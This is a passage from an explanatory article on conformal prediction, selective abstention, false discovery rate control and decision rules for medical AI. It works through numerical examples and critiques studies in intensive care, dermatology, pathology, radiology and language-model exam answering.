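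With a cost of 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for a referral, the model answers for the first four patients under Chow's rule. One answer is wrong and six patients are referred, for a total cost of 16. Referring all ten would have cost 10, and answering for only the first three would have cost 7. A threshold of 0.95 would keep only those three answers, which are all correct. This is weak evidence for raising the threshold, because a model that was wrong half the time would still get three answers in a row right one time in eight.

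### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

The same calculation gives the number of correct answers needed to support a claimed error rate. If the selective error is e, the chance that m answers in a row are all correct is (1 − e)^m. To claim with 95% confidence that e is below 1%, developers need a run of correct answers that would have less than a 5% chance of happening if e were 1% or more. At e = 1%, that chance is 5.004% for 298 answers and 4.954% for 299, so they need 299 answered cases without an error.

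If some answers are wrong, the developers need more cases. The *exact binomial bound* on the selective error, given k errors in m answers, is the value of e that solves

P(B ≤ k) = 0.05,

where B is the number of errors in m answers that each have a chance e of being wrong. To support a selective error below 1%, the developers need 473 answered cases if one is wrong and 628 if two are. The model in the earlier example, with 14 errors in 700 answers, had an observed selective error of 2%, and its bound is about 3.1%.

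Only answered cases count towards these totals. Getting 299 answered cases takes about 430 labelled patients at an answer rate of 70%, and about 3,000 at 10%. A clinic can lower its selective error by answering only the easiest cases, but it then needs many more labelled patients to prove the improvement.

The developers also have to fix the threshold before they look at the cases used for the bound. If they try 20 thresholds on the same patients and keep the best, it may look safe by luck. They can choose the threshold on one group of patients and check it on another. Or they can divide the permitted 5% by 20 and require 99.75% confidence for each threshold, which raises the number of error-free answers needed from 299 to 597.

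Testing thresholds in a fixed order is more efficient. The developers list them in advance, from strict to lenient, test each at the usual 5% significance level, and stop at the first failure. They can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The list shouldn't start with too strict a threshold, because one with fewer than 299 answered cases fails the test for a 1% error limit even if every answer is right.

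The 95% means that if developers at many hospitals used this procedure, at most 5% of them would wrongly conclude that an unsafe threshold was safe. This guarantee assumes that future patients resemble the sample and that every answered case has a reliable label.

### Why singletons are different

If a clinic answers only when the conformal prediction set contains a single label, more than 10% of its answers can be wrong even with α set to 0.10. This is because α limits the share of misses among all patients, including those for whom the clinic abstains. For the preterm birth model, all the misses occurred in single-label sets, and almost 38% of those sets were wrong.

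Lowering α doesn't necessarily make singletons more reliable. At α = 0.05, the method may miss the true diagnosis for 50 of 1,000 patients, but larger sets might leave only 100 singletons, and half of those could be wrong. The rank argument fails here because it assumes the new patient is equally likely to hold any rank among all the calibration patients, which is no longer true once we look only at patients with singleton sets.

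Under the singleton rule, the software can also answer for the wrong patients. At the skin clinic, with the simple score, a diagnosis enters the set when its probability is at least 0.18. A patient with 0.49 for a mole and 0.17 for each of the other three diagnoses gets the singleton "mole", although that answer has a 51% chance of being wrong by the model's own probabilities. A patient with 0.79 for a mole and 0.19 for melanoma gets a set of two, so the software abstains. Under Chow's rule with all errors weighted equally, the software would never answer for the first patient while abstaining for the second.

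The clinic can still select patients with singleton prediction sets if it counts the errors among them in a separate labelled sample and applies the binomial bound. Other methods, such as false discovery control, choose the threshold to limit errors among the selected patients.

### Intensive care: when confidence points the wrong way

Abstention reduces errors only if the model is right more often when it is confident. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested this on intensive care patients. Five models predicted whether each patient had each of 25 conditions, such as kidney failure or coronary artery disease. One model used measurements over time from the health record, one used chest X-rays, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) used both.

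The selection function was *entropy*, which for a condition with probability p is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is highest when p is 50% and falls towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. The researchers varied the threshold and measured how well each model ranked the patients it still answered for. Their main measure was AUROC, the share of all pairs of one patient with the condition and one without in which the model gives the higher probability to the patient who has it, so guessing scores 50%.

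| Model | All patients | Averaged over abstention thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Health record only | 68.1% | 62.5% |
| X-ray only | 65.4% | 64.3% |
| MeTra | 70.7% | 66.1% |
| DrFuse | 72.6% | 67.7% |
| MedFuse | 73.9% | 70.5% |

For all five models, the last column is lower than the one before it. It would be higher if the models had abstained on the right patients. All three models that combine records and X-rays did better in the last column than either single-source model, although according to the study's introduction, combining the two makes selective prediction substantially worse.

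Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to calibration that differs between patients with and without a condition. For MedFuse, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.1 percentage points across all patients, but 49.2 points among patients with the condition and 8.9 among those without it. In all three combined models, conditions with a larger gap among the patients who had them tended to have worse selective results. As MedFuse abstained more, its ranking improved steadily for three conditions with small gaps but stayed near chance for several with large gaps.

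This explanation is weaker than it looks, because even a well-calibrated model can have a large gap among patients who have the condition. If 6% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a 6% probability, the model is perfectly calibrated, but it always answers "no" with 94% confidence. That answer is wrong for every patient who has the condition, so the gap is 94 points among them and 6 among the others. The reported figures for "other upper respiratory disease" are almost the same. The model that used only health records had gaps of 91.9 and 6.2 points, and an overall gap of just 1. These figures suggest that the condition is rare and the model can barely detect it, which recalibration can't fix.

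The choice of measure probably also contributes. When a condition is rare, the probabilities with the lowest entropy are nearly all close to zero, so a strict threshold leaves mostly patients predicted to be healthy. Few of them have the condition, and the model has little basis for ranking them. Lechuga López and colleagues note that their measures collapse at extreme thresholds for this reason. But selective error can fall at the same time. For example, if 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition and a model answers "no" only for the 500 at lowest risk, ten of whom have it, the selective error is 2%, compared with 10% for answering "no" for everyone. It would be 2% even if the ranking within the 500 were pure chance.

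Those ten patients are still the main concern, because the model is confident about them and nobody reviews their cases. A hospital should therefore count, for each condition, how many patients who have it are confidently classified as not having it. Neither an average over 25 conditions nor a ranking measure gives that number.

The results of two attempted remedies fit this reading. *Temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant to correct overconfidence, left MedFuse's selective AUROC at 70.5%, as expected, because dividing by a constant doesn't change which patients the model is most confident about. Giving more weight to rare conditions during training raised the figure to 76.4%, above the same model's 74.2% for all patients, but more than doubled the overall calibration gap, to 4.9 points. The extra weight pushes probabilities up, so the confident group probably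 contained more patients with a "yes". Lechuga López and colleagues are more cautious, because the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. All the results come from one collection of past hospital data.

### Language models on medical exam questions

A language model can decline to answer a multiple-choice question by choosing an option to abstain. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 2,000 questions, half from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, and half from AMBOSS, a private collection. The models included four of OpenAI's GPT models and several open families, such as Llama, Phi and Qwen.

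For each question, GPT-4.1-mini identified the clue that mattered most for the answer and rewrote the question without it. The researchers presented both the original and the rewritten question with and without an option to abstain, which made four versions. They also built conformal sets from the probabilities of the options, with a 90% coverage target.

The table shows results on MedQA for some of the open models, prompted without worked examples or instructions to reason. The accuracy among answered questions is calculated from the reported accuracy and abstention rate, since abstaining on an intact question counted as a wrong answer.

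| Model | Correct when it had to answer | Abstained, intact question | Correct among answered | Abstained, clue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 38% | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 13% | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 26% | 41% | 28% | 39% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 1% | 68% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 3% | 71% | 4% |

Only Qwen2.5 7B became clearly more accurate by abstaining, and it declined more than a third of the questions to do so. Qwen3 0.6B abstained often but almost at random, and slightly less when the clue was missing. Phi-4 and Llama hardly ever abstained. They declined only 3% or 4% of the altered questions, but a much higher rate would have been justified, because their accuracy fell to 54% and 56% when the clue was missing and they had no option to abstain.

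The instructions may be partly responsible. They stated that one option was correct and added, "Please make your best effort and select the correct answer." An exam candidate would take that as a request to guess. Machcha and colleagues also report that asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference, but that prompt ended with an instruction to output only the option, so it was a weak test of reasoning.

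A small human check supports the view that models abstain too rarely. Annotators judged that an expert would abstain on 38 of 49 altered questions. The Qwen models tested abstained on five of those 38, and on two of the 11 that an expert could have answered.

The GPT results are harder to interpret. All four models have an abstention rate of exactly zero in every condition, which may be due to a fault in how the study recorded their answers. Some of their results for intact and altered questions are also identical to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

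Adding an option to abstain can enlarge conformal sets without making a model more uncertain, because it adds a label to every question. To reach 90% coverage, a model guessing at random would need sets averaging about 4.5 labels with five options and about 5.4 with six. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4.1 nano's sets on MedQA contained all five options before the abstention option was added and all six afterward, so that increase can't reflect greater uncertainty. Machcha and colleagues conclude from the larger sets that the option to abstain makes models more uncertain, and that it does so more than removing the clue does. Abstention rates and the accuracy of the remaining answers are better evidence than set size.

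Newer models have superseded all of those in the study. For late 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes figures on how often leading models guess, based on *AA-Omniscience*, its benchmark of 6,000 factual questions from six domains. The benchmark is not specifically medical, so it is only a rough guide to how a model would behave in a clinic. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

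Differences in these rates, which are not themselves selective errors, can produce large differences in selective error. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first has a rate of 59%, so it gets 236 of the other 400 wrong and declines 164, which gives it an answer rate of 84% and a selective error of 28%. The second has a rate of 11%, so it gets 44 wrong and declines 356, which gives it an answer rate of 64% and a selective error of 7%.

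Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that ordinary grading encourages guessing, because a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank. The firm's own index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, and gives zero for declining. By Chow's reasoning, a model scored this way should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a hospital considers an error ten times as bad as a referral, the model should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. A model that maximizes its expected score on the index would therefore answer too often in that hospital.

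## Separate guarantees for patients acted on and patients deferred

When a clinic acts on a model's clearest cases and defers the rest, a coverage guarantee for all patients together need not hold within either group. Suppose the prediction sets for 950 of 1,000 patients contain the true diagnosis, which is 95% coverage. The clinic acts on the 600 clearest cases, and 594 of their sets (99%) contain the true diagnosis. That leaves 356 correct sets among the 400 deferred patients, so coverage is only 89% for the group that most needs a reliable list of possible diagnoses.

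Errors can also be concentrated among the cases acted on. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, looked for molecules active against HIV in a collection where only 3% are. Their prediction sets had 90% coverage, but about 80% of the molecules whose set contained only "active" were inactive. At 99% coverage, the figure was still above 35%. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, also studied molecules for activity against HIV and found that the nonconformity score determines which group has too little coverage. Coverage was too low for the molecules the model rated least likely to be active when they used APS, and for those rated most likely when they used a simpler score.

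*StratCP*, which Jin, Moon and Zitnik present in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, limits the share of wrong diagnoses among the patients acted on and separately controls the coverage of prediction sets among the deferred patients. The method uses an existing model's outputs without retraining the model, but it needs labelled calibration cases from the clinic that will use it.

### The false discovery rate

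A *call* here is a diagnosis on which the clinic acts without further testing. The *false discovery rate*, or FDR, is the expected value of

(number of wrong calls) / (number of calls)

in a batch of patients, where a batch without calls counts as zero. If one of 20 calls in a batch is wrong, the proportion for that batch is 5%. The FDR averages this proportion over many possible batches and calibration sets.

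Selective error, by contrast, pools all the calls, so it can differ widely from the FDR. Suppose the software receives one patient at a time, makes a call for one in ten and gets half of those calls wrong. Nine batches in ten contain no call and count as 0%, while one in 20 contains a wrong call and counts as 100%. The FDR is therefore 5%, although the selective error is 50%. The two measures are close only when nearly every batch contains many calls.

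### Selecting patients under an error budget

StratCP first gives each proposed call a *conformal p-value*, which is small when the model rarely made a mistake with that much confidence on the calibration cases. With the score that Jin and Candès recommend, and no ties, it is

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration calls with higher confidence) / (n + 1),

where n counts all the calibration cases, including those the model got right.

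The rank argument applies again if we list the wrong calls among 199 calibration patients and one new patient from most to least confident. The first ten places hold at most ten of the 200 patients, so under exchangeability the new patient has at most a 10 in 200 chance of being in one of them. The chance that her call is wrong and has a p-value of 0.05 or less is therefore at most 5%. This bound applies across all patients, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that a particular call has a 5% chance of being wrong.

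StratCP then applies the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which compares each p-value with a limit that rises with its rank. Suppose five patients arrive together and the clinic has an error budget of 5%. The limit for the kth smallest p-value is then 0.05 × k/5.

| Patient | Confidence | Wrong calibration calls with higher confidence | p-value | Limit | Estimated share of wrong calls down to this row |
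|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 2.5% |
| B | 0.97 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 6.3% |
| C | 0.95 | 5 | 0.030 | 0.03 | 5.0% |
| D | 0.88 | 9 | 0.050 | 0.04 | 6.3% |
| E | 0.60 | 29 | 0.150 | 0.05 | 15.0% |

The procedure finds the last row in which the p-value is no higher than the limit, and selects every patient down to that row. Here that row is patient C's, so the clinic acts on A, B and C and defers D and E. The procedure selects B even though her p-value is above the limit in her own row.

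The last column shows why. At patient C's level of confidence, the calibration cases give an estimated 5 × 0.030 = 0.15 wrong calls among five patients. The clinic would act on three of them, so the estimated error rate among those patients is 0.15/3, or 5%, which is just within the budget. Acting on patient D as well would raise the estimate to 0.25/4, or 6.3%.

Patient B's result depends on who else is in the batch. If patient C's confidence had been 0.60, only A would have met a limit, and the clinic would have deferred B even though her own findings were the same. Patient D, whom the clinic defers here, would get a call in a batch of one, where the limit is 0.05. That would be hard to explain to either woman. A pathology laboratory can collect a week's slides and process them together, but an emergency department usually can't wait for a batch.

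Jin and Candès prove that the FDR stays within the budget if the calibration cases and new patients are independent draws from the same population, and they extend the proof to certain kinds of exchangeable data. The calibration set also has to be large enough to produce small p-values, since the smallest possible p-value with n calibration cases is 1/(n + 1). To act on just ten of 500 patients with a 5% budget, the clinic needs p-values of 0.001 or less, which require at least 999 calibration cases.

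### Prediction sets for the deferred patients

Patients D and E now need prediction sets. If easy cases pull the usual threshold down, as in the opening example, it will be too low for these patients. StratCP therefore calibrates only on cases that it would also have deferred. Suppose it would have deferred 80 of the 199 calibration cases. For 95% coverage, the threshold is then the 77th smallest of those 80 scores, because ⌈81 × 0.95⌉ = 77, instead of the 190th smallest of all 199.

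The calibration labels helped decide who was deferred, so the calibration cases and the new patient played different parts in the selection. To choose the 80 cases, Jin and Ren correct for this difference by swapping the roles of the new patient and a calibration case. To test whether "melanoma" belongs in patient D's set, the software treats her as a calibration case with melanoma and one of the calibration cases as the new patient. It reruns the selection and keeps that calibration case if it would now be deferred. It repeats this for every calibration case and every possible diagnosis.

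The calibration cases kept are exchangeable with patient D, given that she was deferred, so the rank argument works within this smaller group. Jin and Ren prove that coverage among deferred patients is at least 1 − α for any selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases. If no scores tie, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most the average of 1/(number of cases kept + 1).

A strong model may defer too few cases for this step. Only deferred cases count toward the minimum of 19 calibration cases for a 95% target, however many easy cases the clinic has labelled.

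### The utility graph

A set can have the right coverage and still combine diagnoses in an unhelpful way. StratCP has an optional *utility graph* that links diagnoses and weights each link by how useful it is to list the two together. According to Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, the project's web page, the weights can reflect neighbouring grades of severity, tumour grade or shared treatment.

The software starts with the most probable diagnosis and adds others in an order that combines their probability with their links to the diagnoses already listed. Calibration then determines how far down this order each set goes. Suppose a model gives a retina a 0.45 probability of mild disease, 0.22 of severe and 0.20 of moderate. A set of two chosen by probability alone would be "mild or severe", but strong links between neighbouring grades would make it "mild or moderate". The coverage guarantee still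 holds because the developers fix the weights given to probability and links before calibration, though the sets may be longer if more probable diagnoses move down the order.

Linking diagnoses that share a treatment could be dangerous in the skin clinic. A patient might have probabilities of 0.55 for a mole, 0.23 for melanoma and 0.20 for seborrhoeic keratosis. Moles and keratoses are both harmless, so the graph might move keratosis ahead of melanoma. A set of "mole or seborrhoeic keratosis" is clinically coherent, but the GP would send the patient home. "Mole or melanoma" is more useful because the two need different treatment.

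### Results in eye disease and brain tumours

Jin, Moon and Zitnik tested StratCP with two *foundation models*, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. One was for photographs of the retina and the other was for tissue slides. The researchers mainly compared StratCP with using standard conformal prediction and acting on every patient whose prediction set contained only one label. The error budget was 5%.

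For 39 eye conditions, StratCP made calls for an average of 119.2 patients with an FDR of 4.8%, while the standard method made calls for 97.5 with an FDR of 4.0%. Both were within budget, so StratCP gained about 22 patients. These figures imply roughly 5.7 wrong calls against 3.9, so about 8% of the additional calls were wrong. The comparison is also not quite equal, because a singleton requires the software to exclude 38 other conditions, whereas StratCP only has to judge whether the most probable condition is right.

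The second test was to detect mutations in the *IDH* genes from an ordinary stained slide. These mutations help to define the type of a brain tumour, and detecting them usually requires a molecular test. Among the tumours that StratCP called mutated, the FDR was 4.6%. With the standard method it was 9.6%, almost twice the budget. This is the clearest evidence for controlling errors among the selected patients directly, because a laboratory relying on the 95% coverage would have expected about half as many wrong calls.

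In the third test, the researchers tried to identify people with glioma, a common type of brain tumour, who would live at least 18 months. Of those StratCP selected, 95.4% lived that long, compared with 77.7% for a rule that applied the 18-month cut-off to the model's best estimate. Standard conformal prediction was too cautious to be much use, selecting an average of 2.1 people, compared with 36.6 for StratCP. Deferred patients got a lower limit on their survival time instead of a list of diagnoses.

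The budget doesn't always apply to each diagnosis separately. In the documentation for mims-harvard's *StratCP* code, the IDH task has a budget for each type of call, but the 39 eye conditions share one. With about 119 calls and a shared 5% budget, all six or so errors could fall on one rare disease, and every call of that disease could be wrong. A second paper titled *Act or Defer* applies StratCP to predictions from electronic health records, including pancreatic cancer. It controls the FDR for each class separately and reports the largest gains for the rarer and more serious ones.

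Jin and colleagues estimate that diagnosing a glioblastoma from the slide alone would save 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 per case, or $12.5 million a year in the United States. The annual figure implies that about 7,600 patients a year would go without molecular tests. These savings are projected from stored slides and have not yet been tested in prospective trials.

### Conformal triage

*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) divides patients into three groups without building prediction sets. A model estimates the probability that a head CT scan shows a serious abnormality, such as bleeding or a tumour. Scans above an upper cut-off count as high risk, and those below a lower cut-off count as low risk. Those in between count as uncertain and go to a radiologist without a prediction.

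The guarantees concern *predictive values*. The positive predictive value is the share of high-risk scans that are abnormal, and the negative predictive value is the share of low-risk scans that are normal. To set the upper cut-off, the software starts at the strictest value and relaxes it for as long as a binomial bound keeps the error rate among high-risk scans below the chosen limit. It sets the lower cut-off in the same way. (The paper's formal statement of its goal describes false positive and false negative rates instead, but the algorithm counts errors within each risk group.)

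Once the cut-offs are set, the software can sort each scan on arrival, regardless of which other patients are waiting. The guarantee is also firmer than an FDR guarantee because it holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, for the hospital's own calibration set, while an FDR guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. But patients in the uncertain group get no list of possible diagnoses and no guarantee.

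Triage reduced false positives from 233 to 8, compared with a single cut-off at a negative predictive value of 95%, while abstaining on 14% of scans. The share of flagged scans that were false alarms fell from 45% to 5%. These percentages imply that the number of flagged scans fell from about 520 to 160, and the number of abnormal scans correctly flagged from about 285 to 150. Nearly half of the abnormal scans that the single cut-off would have sent to the front of the queue lost their priority. A hospital might accept that if radiologists read the uncertain scans soon afterwards.

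Like marginal coverage, the guarantees of both methods hold on average over a group, not for each individual patient. In the eye results, for example, the additional calls were riskier than the 4.8% average for their group.

### When the case mix changes

Predictive values and the FDR depend on how common the disease is. Suppose the low-risk group includes 90% of normal scans and 10% of abnormal ones. If 10% of 1,000 scans are abnormal, the group has 810 normal and 10 abnormal scans, and 1.2% of its low-risk labels are wrong. If 30% are abnormal, it has 630 and 30, and 4.5% are wrong, even though the scanner and the model are the same. Class-conditional coverage would still hold after this kind of shift, but a limit on errors among selected patients would not.

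Differences in labelling can cause a similar problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues set their cut-offs on 3,000 scans with labels from routine radiology reports, then tested them on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had examined closely. With the targets for both predictive values at 95%, one version of the method abstained on 13.9% of these scans and had a negative predictive value of 89.3%. About one "low-risk" scan in nine was abnormal, more than twice the permitted share. They attribute this to abnormalities missed in the routine reports, which made the calibration scans look healthier than they were. The 13.9% is also the closest result to the advertised 14% abstention rate. At the targets given in the text, 90% and 95%, the same version abstained on 5% of the routine scans and 8% of the closely examined ones.

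Correcting a model for a change in prevalence can lead to the release of more patients who later die, even when coverage meets its target. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied models trained on one group of lung cancer patients to 123 others, 28 of whom died within two years. Patients were released without review if their prediction set contained only "survives". With one threshold for everyone and a 90% coverage target, a model based on clinical data released nobody. After the researchers adjusted its probabilities to the new death rate, only 42.5% of patients needed review and coverage was 91%, but 39% of the patients who died had been released.

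About 15% of the released patients died. An FDR budget would limit this error rate, but the rate can look acceptable even when most of the sick patients are released. If 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a clinic can release 800 people, including 40 of the 50, and only 5% of its "healthy" calls will be wrong. If the share of patients with the disease is below the error budget, releasing everyone would also meet the budget. A clinic that uses StratCP to clear patients therefore also needs to limit the share of sick patients it releases.

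Separate thresholds for death and survival came closer to this. They cut the share of deaths released to 1.7%, but sent 95.6% of patients to review. At a 90% target, the software needs at least nine deaths in the calibration set before it can release anyone, and Li and colleagues had an average of seven among their 31 calibration patients. When they used 61, 85% of patients still went to review, and only 31 patients were left to check the result. A hospital in this position can't quickly collect more labels, because each one takes two years.

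## From a set of diagnoses to an admissible action

A GP whose software lists "mole or melanoma" still has to decide what to do with the patient. To decide, she has to weigh the harm each action would do under each diagnosis on the list.

### Admissible actions

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) works through such a choice for chest X-rays. Its model classifies each image as normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity, a shadow that can have many causes. The doctor can take no action, prescribe antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order further tests. The paper gives each combination of category and action a utility from 0 to 10. The table shows the harm, which is 10 minus the utility.

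| Action | Harm if normal | Harm if pneumonia | Harm if COVID-19 | Harm if lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Antibiotics | 8 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Quarantine | 8 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Further testing | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

An *admissible action* is one whose harm stays within an agreed limit for every diagnosis in the prediction set, and the *action set* contains all such actions. Suppose a hospital sets the limit at 6 and a patient's prediction set is "normal or COVID-19". Further testing is the only admissible action, because its harm is 6 if she is healthy and 2 if she has COVID-19, while each of the other actions could do harm of 8 or 10. For "pneumonia or lung opacity", both antibiotics and testing are admissible, so the doctor can choose between them on other grounds, such as an allergy. If the hospital lowers the limit to 5, no action on the list is admissible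 for "normal or COVID-19", and the software has to defer the case.

If 90% of prediction sets contain the true diagnosis, a doctor who always takes an admissible action keeps the harm within the limit for at least 90% of patients. This percentage is again an average over patients and calibration sets.

A broad set can be actionable in this sense. With the limit at 6, the full set of four diagnoses, which excludes none of them, also leaves testing as the only admissible one of the four actions. But under the same table, testing would also be the choice for a patient the doctor knew nothing about. The full set therefore helps only if the doctor would otherwise have done something else, such as sending the patient home.

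Here, "admissible" always means within the limit on harm. Decision theorists instead call an action admissible unless some other action *dominates* it, meaning the other is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one. By that definition, all four actions are admissible for the full set, because each is the best one for some condition. This includes taking no action, even though that would leave pneumonia untreated. An action can also be within the harm limit but dominated. For a patient whose set is "normal" alone, testing is within the limit of 6, but taking no action dominates it.

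### The max-min rule

If the hospital has not agreed on a limit, or if several actions are admissible, Kiyani and colleagues recommend the *max-min rule*, which chooses the action whose lowest utility across the diagnoses in the set is highest. In terms of harm, the doctor picks the action with the smallest worst-case harm. For "normal or COVID-19", the worst-case harms are 10 for no action, 8 for antibiotics, 8 for quarantine and 6 for testing, so she orders tests. The full set gives the same four numbers and the same decision.

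With this table, every set of two or more diagnoses leads to testing. The rule recommends antibiotics only for "pneumonia" alone, quarantine only for "COVID-19" alone and no action only for "normal" alone. Shortening a patient's set from four diagnoses to two would improve the mean set size, but the rule would still recommend testing.

The rule suits a doctor who wants to state a limit on harm for each patient, such that the limits hold for at least 1 − α of patients and are as low as possible on average. Finance has a similar measure, *value at risk*. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if the doctor knows only the prediction sets and their coverage, and α is below 0.5, no other rule does better for the least favourable population consistent with that coverage.

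They also prove that, for this aim, she loses nothing by working from a set instead of the full probabilities, provided the sets are the best ones for the decision. Ordinary conformal sets usually aren't, because they are built without regard to the available actions.

### Risk-Averse Calibration

Kiyani and colleagues therefore propose *Risk-Averse Calibration* (RAC), which takes the actions into account when building the sets. In an invented example with two patients, the model assigns probability only to "normal" and "COVID-19". Anna has a 10% probability of COVID-19 and Ben has 45%.

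For Anna, the software can list only "normal" and recommend no action, which has a 90% probability of doing no harm. Or it can recommend testing, whose harm is at most 6 whatever she has. Covering the last 10% of probability raises the limit on her harm by 6, or 0.6 per percentage point. For Ben, covering the last 45% also raises the limit by 6, or only 0.13 per percentage point.

RAC puts the same price on coverage for everyone. For each patient, it chooses the combination of set and action that minimises

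limit on harm − β × probability covered,

where β is the price. The calibration set determines the lowest β at which the sets reach the coverage target, with the same allowance for the new patient as in ordinary conformal prediction. If β is 20, or 0.2 per percentage point, Ben gets a test and Anna doesn't.

Ben's set contains all four diagnoses, even though the model has ruled out pneumonia and lung opacity. RAC includes every diagnosis for which the harm from the chosen action stays within the stated limit, and testing causes a harm of at most 6 under any of the four. A doctor who took the size of this set as a measure of the model's uncertainty would badly overestimate it.

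Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on a public collection of chest X-rays, using a neural network trained on 70% of the images. They compared it with a policy that calibrates the network's probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected utility. That policy took no action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With α at 0.02, RAC took no action for fewer than 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% lower.

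### Harm outside the set

The max-min rule ignores any diagnosis that isn't in the set. If the set contains only "normal", the rule recommends no action, however serious a missed illness would be. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that even a small chance of the set omitting the true diagnosis can account for most of the expected harm if the missed disease is severe enough.

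They ask how high the expected harm of an action could be if the set has a probability of at least 1 − α of containing the true diagnosis. In the worst case, the patient has the most harmful diagnosis inside the set with a probability of 1 − α and the most harmful one outside it with a probability of α. The expected harm is then

worst harm inside + α × (worst harm outside − worst harm inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. Their rule picks the action for which this total is smallest. At α = 0, it becomes the max-min rule.

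For the set "normal" with α at 0.05, taking no action has a total of 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Testing has a total of 6, because its worst case is a healthy patient, who is already inside the set, so no action is the better choice. If a missed illness caused harm M instead of 10, the total for no action would be 0.05 × M, which exceeds testing's total of 6 once M is above 120. With the original table, the two rules agree on every set for any α below 50%, so the objection matters only when the stakes are much higher.

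Wang and Dobriban tested this by multiplying by ten the harm of leaving an illness untreated or treating it as the wrong illness. A missed case of COVID-19 then has a harm of 100, while a needless test still has a harm of 6. The max-min rule still recommends the same action for every set. Applying the formula to the new harms shows when Wang and Dobriban's rule recommends a different action from the max-min rule.

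| Prediction set | Max-min action | α above which the new rule orders tests instead |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Quarantine | 3.0% |
| Pneumonia | Antibiotics | 4.5% |
| Normal | No action | 6.0% |

They also developed *Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction* (ROCP), which builds prediction sets for this rule much as RAC does for max-min. In these studies, "loss" is the harm that the table assigns to the action taken. With the original harms, ROCP left fewer ill patients without action than RAC but had a slightly higher average loss. With the tenfold harms, ROCP almost eliminated untreated illness, and its average loss stayed stable as α grew, while RAC's rose sharply.

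Some of that success comes simply from testing everyone. Once α is above 6%, the rule orders tests for every possible set, so nobody is left untreated. This may well be right when the stakes are so high, but the prediction sets then don't affect what happens to the patient.

The formula also treats α as the chance of a miss for each individual patient. The proof assumes this individual coverage, which no method can guarantee for findings like X-ray images. Wang and Dobriban apply the rule to sets with ordinary marginal coverage. A patient whose set is "normal" may have a 0.1% or a 20% chance of illness, and the rule uses 5% for both. Singletons from a weak model can be wrong far more often than α, as in the preterm birth study, so the allowance for harm outside the set can be too small where it matters most. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge the gap and rely on their experiments to show that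 the rule still helps.

### Would calibrated probabilities serve better?

Hullman and colleagues argue that calibrated probabilities are the ideal way to express uncertainty to a doctor who wants to minimize expected harm, because she can use them to calculate the expected harm of each action. A prediction set lacks information she needs about which of its diagnoses are more likely.

Anna and Ben illustrate the loss. An ordinary conformal set with a cut-off of 8% would be "normal or COVID-19" for both, so the max-min rule would recommend testing both. But a test would lower Ben's expected harm from 4.5 to 4.2 and raise Anna's from 1.0 to 5.6, so by that measure only Ben should be tested. RAC would also distinguish between them, but only because it uses the model's probabilities to build the sets.

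This doctor also can't choose an action from the prediction set alone. If she treats the two diagnoses as equally likely, testing and quarantine tie for the lowest expected harm. If she takes into account that healthy patients outnumber COVID-19 patients ten to one at her clinic, doing nothing has the lowest expected harm. Hullman and colleagues conclude that good use of a prediction set is underspecified for anyone who isn't especially averse to risk.

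Kiyani and colleagues accept that calibrated probabilities suit people who want to minimise expected harm. But they argue that medicine often calls for protection against bad outcomes instead, and Hullman and colleagues agree that this aim may be reasonable for diagnosis and treatment.

But a hospital that fears missing illness can also assign more harm to missed cases. In the X-ray table, a needless test has a harm of 6 and an ignored case of COVID-19 has a harm of 10, which are odd values for a cautious hospital. With these values, when the alternative is a healthy patient, testing has a lower expected harm than no action only if the probability of COVID-19 is above 6/14, or 43%. If an ignored case had a harm of 100, testing would be better from about 6%. The table's values, rather than the pursuit of expected utility, may therefore account for much of the 60% of COVID-19 patients left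 without action in the RAC experiment. Value at risk is also a strange way to express caution, since it disregards how bad the worst outcomes are. On this point, Wang and Dobriban's objection supports using probabilities.

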